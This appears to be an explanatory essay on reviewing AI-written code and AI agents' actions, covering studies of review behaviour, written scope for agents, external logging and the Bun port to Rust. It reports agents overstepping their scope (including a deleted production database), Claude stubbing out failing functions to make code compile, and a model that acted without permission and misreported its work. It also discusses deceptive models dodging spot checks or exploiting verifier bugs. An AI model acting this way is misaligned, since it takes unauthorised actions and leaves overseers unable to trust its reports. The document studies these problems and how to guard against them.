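| Evidence | What the reviewer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | The guard is in the right place, and the new test tries a piece of text | Whether the guard rejects everything it should |
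| Description | The agent meant to reject all non-boolean values | Which tests passed, and when |
| Step 9, a search | Five other files use this lookup, and the agent opened one | Whether the other four supply numbers |
| Step 12, the agent's explanation | The agent says it chose `not in` for simplicity | Whether that was the real reason |
| Step 14, a test run after the last edit | Only the agent's own test ran, and it passed | Whether the project's existing tests pass |

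A reviewer who remembers that Python treats 1 as equal to `True` can find the fault from the diff alone. For anyone else, none of the five rows reveals it. The cited steps narrow the search because they show that the agent tested only text and that other files might supply numbers. The reviewer can then try the number 1, which exposes the fault. A guard that checked the value's type would have rejected that number.

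### Labels and prompts

Provenance is the only thing reviewers need that a trajectory directly provides, and the easiest way to pass it on is to label code as AI-written. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this information on 28 people, most of them students. Each had to find and repair faults in three small Java programs that GitHub Copilot had partly written. The researchers told half of them where the code came from. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised a model wrote it.

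The informed group fixed 57.7% of the faults on average, compared with 44.6% for the others, and reported more effort. They did better on eight of the twelve faults, the same on three and worse on one. The overall difference is barely statistically significant. The participants were also repairing code they knew needed checking, so a professional deciding whether to approve a pull request may react differently.

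In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record where 32 practitioners from 20 organisations looked as they each reviewed four short Python files. In two of the files, a comment attributed certain passages to a fictional AI tool, though people had written all the original code. The researchers varied which passages had the label so they could compare reactions to identical code.

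Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length as before, which suggests that they read no more closely, although many had said they reviewed AI-written code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them, so we don't know whether the extra time improved the reviews.

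The label also contained a prompt, which 14 participants used. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between prompt and code to see whether they matched. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for. The other two did both. In one passage, the prompt was to convert Celsius to kelvin and the function did so, but a comment inside the function referred to Fahrenheit. A reviewer who compares all three can tell that the comment is wrong, but one who reads the prompt only as an explanation may assume that the code matches it.

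Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping prompts outside the code and letting reviewers open them when needed, along with the whole conversation if it had more than one message. Agent Trace records can link to these prompts and conversations.

### Over-reliance on plausible code

A reviewer relies too heavily on automation when they accept a wrong suggestion they should have questioned. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments on AI-written code. In the largest, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. They varied the revision's complexity and whether its label named a person or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

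This result suggests that reviewers approve bad code because they cannot easily see what is wrong with it, whoever they believe wrote it. If so, making a change easier to read should help more than labelling its author. The experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that labels do help, but it was much smaller and measured repairs. Another experiment in the summary, with 47 participants, found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. That experiment studied writing code, not reviewing it, but a reviewer who is reassured by the author's confidence would also trust the code too much.

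Rahman and colleagues themselves surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who answered matching questions about changes from people and from AI:

| Answer | Changes from people | Changes from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Working through critical cases oneself is what usually justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
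| Unclear ownership is a main reason to pause a review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The survey measured what reviewers say they do, so their reported wariness of AI-written code does not show that over-reliance is rare. Participants in the eye-tracking study also said they read more carefully, but the recordings did not support this.

### How much review takes place

Many changes from agents are never read carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' pull requests in popular GitHub repositories, defined as those with at least 100 stars, and then compared agents' and people's requests within the repositories that had both.

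| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews from AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviews from people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviews from people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing only 15.9% of the requests in the first column. The other two columns suggest that much of this depends on how often people review any requests in the repository. In repositories where both agents and people contribute, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of those from other people.

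People's behavior in reviews changes more. In the shared repositories, 25.9% of people's comments on agents' requests were commands to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% of their comments on people's requests. The remaining comments include brief replies such as "thanks", so people probably evaluated fewer than 15.9% of requests in depth. However, a maintainer may read a change closely and approve it without commenting.

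When people do review AI-written code, they take longer to agree. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which they went through 11.8% more rounds than with human-written code. Estes and colleagues cite the same analysis, which found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also discussed understanding and testing and shared knowledge. A review by AI alone may therefore find faults but leave nobody on the team who understands the change.

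### Output designed for review

If complexity lets errors through, developers can help by presenting their changes differently, most simply by splitting them by purpose. One developer told Pascarella and colleagues that ten small reviews are better than one big one, because nobody will review the big one. Another said that when a tenth of a patch is questionable, the argument over that tenth holds up the rest. If the new tax rate and the rounding were separate changes, the team could merge the rate while still discussing how to round halves.

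An agent's trajectory can help the author decide where to split a change. Estes and colleagues propose grouping edits from the same cycle of reproducing a problem, changing the code and checking the result. They would also list files that serve no goal, such as a script the agent forgot to delete. The author still has to check that the parts are independent. In one of the 2018 threads, a reviewer thought part of a change was unrelated, and the author explained that another part needed it.

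Generated files can make a change hard to review. Adding one library to a JavaScript project can change thousands of lines in a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency. GitHub can collapse files that a project has marked as generated, so that reviewers first see the lines somebody wrote. But someone could hide an edit in a collapsed file. A project can guard against this by regenerating the file from its source and rejecting the change if the two versions differ. This works only if the generator gives the same result each time. Reviewers should also check any change to the list of files marked as generated, because adding an ordinary source file to that list would collapse it too.

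For some changes, reviewers need to see the effects more than the text. Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, sets up cloud resources from a written description. Its `plan` command compares the description with what already exists and lists the resources Terraform would create, change, replace or delete, without making those changes. Suppose someone renames a database in the description, changing one word. If the cloud provider does not allow renaming, the plan shows that Terraform will delete the database and create an empty one, which few reviewers would guess from the diff.

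A preview is useful only if the approved plan is the one that runs. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later carry out exactly those steps, but it rejects the saved plan if its record of the resources has changed since. Without a saved plan, it calculates a new one when someone applies the change, and the new plan may differ from what the reviewer saw. Some details, such as the address of a new server, remain unknown until the resource exists. The plan also doesn't show what a script attached to a resource will do, so the reviewer has to read the script.

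## Whether these methods carry over to AI agents' actions

A reviewer who has approved a saved Terraform plan doesn't need to watch Terraform carry it out. The case for reviewing AI agents in a similar way is an argument from analogy with compilers and chip-design tools:

1. People may review a source instead of its output if the source has a definite meaning, the pipeline keeps source links, someone lists the unexplained output, and an independent check confirms that output and source correspond.
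2. A well-run compiler or chip-design pipeline meets these four conditions.
3. Developers can make an AI agent meet them too.
4. People may therefore review an agent's instructions and linked records instead of every action.

Programmers are less strict in practice than the first two steps suggest. Most have no proof that their compiler translated a program correctly, and optimisation removes many source links, yet they rarely read machine code. Eline's *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (2026) describes production-ready compilers as products of a software community and not just pieces of code. Many people use the same compiler, so when one user reports a fault, its developers can fix it for everyone. An agent has less of this history because its developer may replace the underlying model within months. Agents therefore need the four conditions more than compilers do, and the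 dispute is mainly about whether agents can meet them.

### One instruction, eight actions

In this invented example, the toy program uses the library `roundlib` to round its totals, and a developer gives an agent the instruction "Update `roundlib` to version 2.1." The agent takes eight actions, which two careful reviewers sort into four groups. An action is *requested* if the instruction names it, *implied* if the agent could not carry out the instruction without it, *routine overhead* if it supports the work and leaves no lasting change, and *unexplained* otherwise.

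| Action | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changes the version of `roundlib` in the project's list of dependencies | Requested | Requested |
| 2. Runs the package manager, which also moves the library `numfmt` from 1.4 to 1.6 | Implied | Unexplained |
| 3. Reads the release notes for version 2.1 | Routine overhead | Routine overhead |
| 4. Runs the tests, two of which fail | Routine overhead | Routine overhead |
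| 5. Changes a function call in `taxcalc.py`, because version 2.1 renamed the function | Implied | Implied |
| 6. Changes the expected total in a test from 0.13 to 0.12 | Implied | Unexplained |
| 7. Clears the package cache on a shared build machine | Routine overhead | Unexplained |
| 8. Posts the log of the failed tests on `roundlib`'s public issue tracker | Unexplained | Unexplained |

The reviewers disagree about actions 2, 6 and 7. In action 2, the new `roundlib` needed `numfmt` 1.5 or later, and the package manager selected the newest version. Reviewer A considers this a normal part of an update, while B points out that 1.5 would have been enough. In action 6, the total before rounding is 0.125, which the old library rounded up and the new one rounds to the nearest even digit. A thinks the test has to match the library, but B thinks nobody asked to change what customers pay. In action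 7, A considers the cache temporary by nature, while B points out that other teams' builds will be slow until it fills up again.

Both reviewers have read the same complete log correctly. Every action in it has a true link to the instruction, because the agent took all eight in response to it, but the reviewers lack a rule for deciding which actions the instruction covers. AdaCore's analysts could justify the compiler's extra test for −1 because the definition of the remainder determines what the result must be, whereas no manual defines "update `roundlib`".

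The developer could have settled all three disagreements by adding: "Let other packages change only as far as `roundlib` requires. Keep every total the same. Change nothing outside the repository." Actions 2, 6 and 7 would then clearly break a rule, and so would action 8. The added text would also expose a conflict, because version 2.1 changes a total. The agent would have to keep the old rounding some other way or ask the developer. The original instruction required the same decision, but nobody had noticed.

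### Vague instructions and written scope

The example illustrates the most obvious objection to the analogy, that instructions to agents don't have a definite meaning. In the system administration experiments in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents crossed at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, by changing the wrong thing or doing more than necessary. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so the rate for everyday work may be much lower. The paper also describes a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups.

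The best reply is that people can write down what the agent is permitted to do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. Each product has a permission checker, a language model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions so that the user doesn't have to. With the original requests, the agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and the checkers approved 54% to 93% of them, depending on the product. For 132 of the 143 actions, however, the broken rule appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's earlier commands.

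Yang and colleagues then added a short statement of scope to each request. One statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and were part of the `auth` component. When the three agents repeated all the tasks, none proposed an action outside the scope in 384 runs. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs had ended with a change outside the scope. The share of runs that ended in the correct state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

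In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a paragraph about scope from the instructions for 76 harmless tasks. With one model, Claude Code then overstepped in 17.1% of runs, up from 0.0%. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways, so its size depends heavily on the task.

These results support reviewing an instruction together with a written scope rather than on its own, but the scope also has to be right. Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they tested only complete and correct ones. Developers have no answer key, but they can at least write some rules once for a whole project, such as which folders an agent may change, and then add only what is specific to each task.

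A statement of scope determines where an agent may act but not always what it should do there. For a task like deleting Alex's old files, the two are nearly the same. For a change to a program, a developer also has to specify how the program should behave, with tests or a formal specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies translating ordinary language into a formal specification as the bottleneck. Language models usually write well-formed formulas, but these often don't have the intended meaning. On one benchmark for planning problems, GPT-4o captured the intended meaning 24.8% of the time and the best specially trained model 34.2%, though newer models probably do better.

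### Links recorded outside the agent

Another objection is that the agent's source links are only self-reports, such as its explanation that it cleared a cache because of the update. By contrast, when a compiler records that an instruction came from line 3, the code that performed the translation makes the link.

Developers can answer part of this objection by recording actions outside the agent. Qu and colleagues used three methods together. They placed a small program in front of commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, to record each use. They also collected the agent software's event stream, because agents often read and edit files through built-in tools that the first method does not record. Finally, they compared the files before and after each run. The event stream still depends on the agent's software, but the file comparison does not, so it can reveal changes that the other two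 records missed, though not messages sent to another computer.

An outside record shows what the agent did and when, but not which part of the instruction an action served. Someone has to reconstruct that link afterwards by comparing the record with the instruction, much as SynAlign reconstructs links between a netlist and its source. A written scope makes the comparison easier, because a reviewer or a program can check whether an action was allowed without knowing why the agent took it.

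It also requires enough information about the target. Yang and colleagues give the example of a command that cancels a job by number. The command doesn't show who owns the job, although the output of an earlier command may. When language models were given a written scope but not the earlier output, they approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations. When they could also read the output, they approved 4%. The output made little difference to approvals overall when the request contained no rule to apply it to.

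Given a scope and an outside record, a program can list the actions that need an explanation, much as developers of aircraft software must account for untraceable machine code. Such a list will contain false alarms. When Qu and colleagues had a person recheck 50 runs, their automatic rules had flagged every run that the person judged to have overstepped, but about a quarter of the flagged runs had not. These false alarms all came from one type of scenario with a faulty rule. The list is also incomplete if the recorder missed an action, and without a written scope its contents depend on who makes it, as the two reviewers of the `roundlib` update found.

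### No fixed translation

The lack of rules for what a prompt means is a bigger problem for comparing language models to compilers than the common objection that a compiler gives the same output every time and a model doesn't. It also matters more than the variation in deciding whether a prompt is a source. *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, an essay that also rejects the comparison, contrasts prompts with Java, which has an 892-page specification. If a program behaves differently from what the specification requires, the Java tools have a bug that someone can fix, but there is no such bug to fix when a prompt leads to code the developer didn't want.

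The best reply is that a pipeline can be trustworthy even if one of its parts is not. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, an essay in favour of the analogy, notes that engineers routinely build systems from unreliable components. This works when something else in the system detects or absorbs the failures. For example, a network connection may corrupt data, but the receiver can detect the corruption with a checksum and request the data again. Translation validation applies the same idea to compilers.

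The objection therefore fails wherever an adequate check exists, as one does for programs written in Djinnlang. Few everyday tasks have such a check, and permission checkers are a weaker substitute. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the recorded actions with a written scope, the checkers still approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope ones, compared with 67% to 92% without it. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 of these actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them because it gave more weight to the risk rating.

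### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

A language model can also translate from a source that does have a definite meaning, such as an existing program. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how up to 64 simultaneous sessions of Anthropic's model Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, and he used a model it had not yet released. He therefore has an interest in the result, but he describes the failures in detail.

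Most of the four conditions held unusually well. The old program determined what the new one should do in nearly every case. The agents translated each Zig file into a Rust file and kept the code as similar as they could, so a person could read the two side by side. They followed a written guide matching Zig patterns to Rust patterns, which Sumner had worked out with Claude over about three hours. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

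Two other sessions of Claude then reviewed each piece of work. They did not see the author's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled and looked plausible but released memory that another part of the program was still using. These reviewers used the same model as the author and may have shared its blind spots. Bun's own tests were more independent. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old program and the new one, and on Linux they made 1,386,826 individual checks. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running.

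The agents needed supervision. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones, which met the request but wasn't what he wanted. It also began to write long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner noticed because he was reading the agents' output as they worked. He told the reviewing sessions to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and Claude stopped doing both within a few hours.

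Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. In one case, a line performed an operation inside a check on its result. The Zig version always performed the operation, but the Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from release builds, which removed the operation too. A reviewer who followed the link between the two lines would have seen what looked like a faithful copy, and debug builds worked correctly.

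Another regression came from a placeholder that was labeled in the code but not replaced in time. Claude had set the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment saying this was a stand-in until a later phase. The smaller block cut the number of long filenames that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Despite these faults, the port is good evidence for the analogy. Nobody could have read the million added lines closely in 11 days. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he also relied on the old program, the tests and the reviewers' findings. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching the Claude Code program on his own computer, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files.

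The analogy also depends on conditions that the port happened to meet. Sumner had a complete working program to translate and more than a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. If he had asked for a new feature, there would have been no old program to define the right behaviour, and the agents might have had to write the tests themselves. Even a perfect translation would have carried over the old program's faults, and the agents did copy an existing error in how Bun counted the entries in a list.

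### A tool that errs and a tool that might mislead

A compiler can make errors, but unless someone has tampered with it, those errors don't depend on who is checking. An agent, however, might take actions its user would not approve and leave them out of its report. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It would continue a task without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and it was not always honest about what it had or had not done. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (Prokerala, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in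 these areas.

The combination of overstepping and inaccurate reporting is a particular concern for reviewers who rely on records, because overstepping produces the actions that most need an explanation and an inaccurate report hides them. The case also shows that one model's good behaviour guarantees little about the next. GPT-6.1 Astra was the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had never gone beyond its authorised target when OpenAI tested what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that results like these have limits, because a model may recognise that it is in a test.

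A sound check doesn't depend on the author's motives. Lean's kernel rejects a false proof whether the model made a mistake or was trying to deceive, and a record kept outside the agent includes any deletion the agent makes, whether or not the agent mentions it. For this reason, Henniger and colleagues describe Djinnlang as a strong form of control over an untrusted model.

This reply applies only to the properties that the verifier checks. Henniger and colleagues point out that a model could write code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs, because Djinnlang does not check speed. They also warn that a bug in the verifier would leave users unprotected from an unsupervised model. An honest but unreliable model would probably hit such a bug only rarely, but a deceptive model might search for one.

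Motive also affects how well spot checks work. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 actions are faulty and a reviewer reads 10 of them. If the faults are in random places, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 42%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the agent can predict which 10 actions the reviewer will read, it can keep them clean, and the chance falls to zero. The reviewer can get the 42% back by choosing the 10 at random after the agent has finished, from a log that the agent cannot edit. Reading only the actions mentioned in the agent's summary gives the agent the choice.

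### Effects that cannot be undone

The argument from analogy assumes that a reviewer can examine output before it takes effect. This is true of a compiled program, which does nothing until someone runs it, so a reviewer can take a week to examine it and then throw it away. But an agent's actions can take effect immediately. Strangers may have read the post on the issue tracker by the time a reviewer classifies it as unexplained.

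Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that an agent can leave an excellent record of an unauthorised action that nobody can put right. They follow an action through seven stages. The table applies these stages to the invented post, assuming its log included customers' names.

| Stage | What to ask | The post on the issue tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised this, and how far did the authority extend? | Nobody did, though the agent had a password that let it post |
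| Action | Which change mattered? | Customers' names became public |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect? | The log has the time, the text and the address |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone have stopped it? | Nowhere |
| Validation | What independent check took place? | None, because the tests cover only the program |
| Recovery | Who can repair the effect? | The developer can ask for the post's removal but cannot recall copies |
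| Contestation | How can someone affected object and get a review? | The customers don't know about the post |

A complete trace of an agent's actions can still leave out almost everything else, including whether anyone authorized them. A password determines what an agent can do, and a log records what it did, but neither establishes that it had permission. Someone with authority can also misuse it, as the signer of the malicious xz archive did.

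Shi and DiFranzo looked for the stages in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. They could clearly identify the agent's tools in 40 documents and its monitoring or traces in 37. They could clearly identify a point where someone could intervene before an action took effect in only 6, an independent check in 4, a means of recovery in 2 and a way to challenge an action in 1. These counts are weak evidence about the systems people use, because one person did most of the classification and systems may have safeguards that their public documents don't describe. Research papers on what agents can do, for example, have little need to cover complaints. The distinction between a record and a remedy doesn't depend on the counts.

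People can reverse more of an action in some kinds of work than in others. A developer can undo a merged code change with one command, but cannot unsend the messages that an automated test sent in the meantime. In a company's web applications, pressing "submit" may start a formal process in a second system, which the first system's undo button does not affect. If an agent cancels a nonrefundable airline ticket, the booking may be impossible to restore, in which case the passenger needs compensation.

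Developers can often give agents the same property that compilers have by separating the proposal from the effect. The agent saves a message as a draft instead of sending it, or lists the files it would delete and waits. A reviewer can then examine the proposal as they would a saved Terraform plan. Some evidence suggests that pausing helps. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in different agent software on 500 tasks. It overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, where they had switched off the permission checks, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing. Across the models they tested, OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks. The two products differ in other ways, so the pause may not explain the whole gap.

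But if the agent asks too often, people may stop reading the questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who nearly always says yes can easily miss an important one. Shi and DiFranzo recommend asking only before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, and showing exactly what will change. For the issue tracker, this means showing the full text of the post, because the question "Report the problem to the library's developers?" would not reveal that the post contains customers' names.

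Approval in advance mainly protects the person who gives it. If an agent cancels a family's booking at one traveller's request, that traveller may have read and approved every detail, but the others lose their seats too. They cannot see the instruction or the log. To object, they would need to learn that an agent had acted, who was responsible for it and how to ask for a correction.
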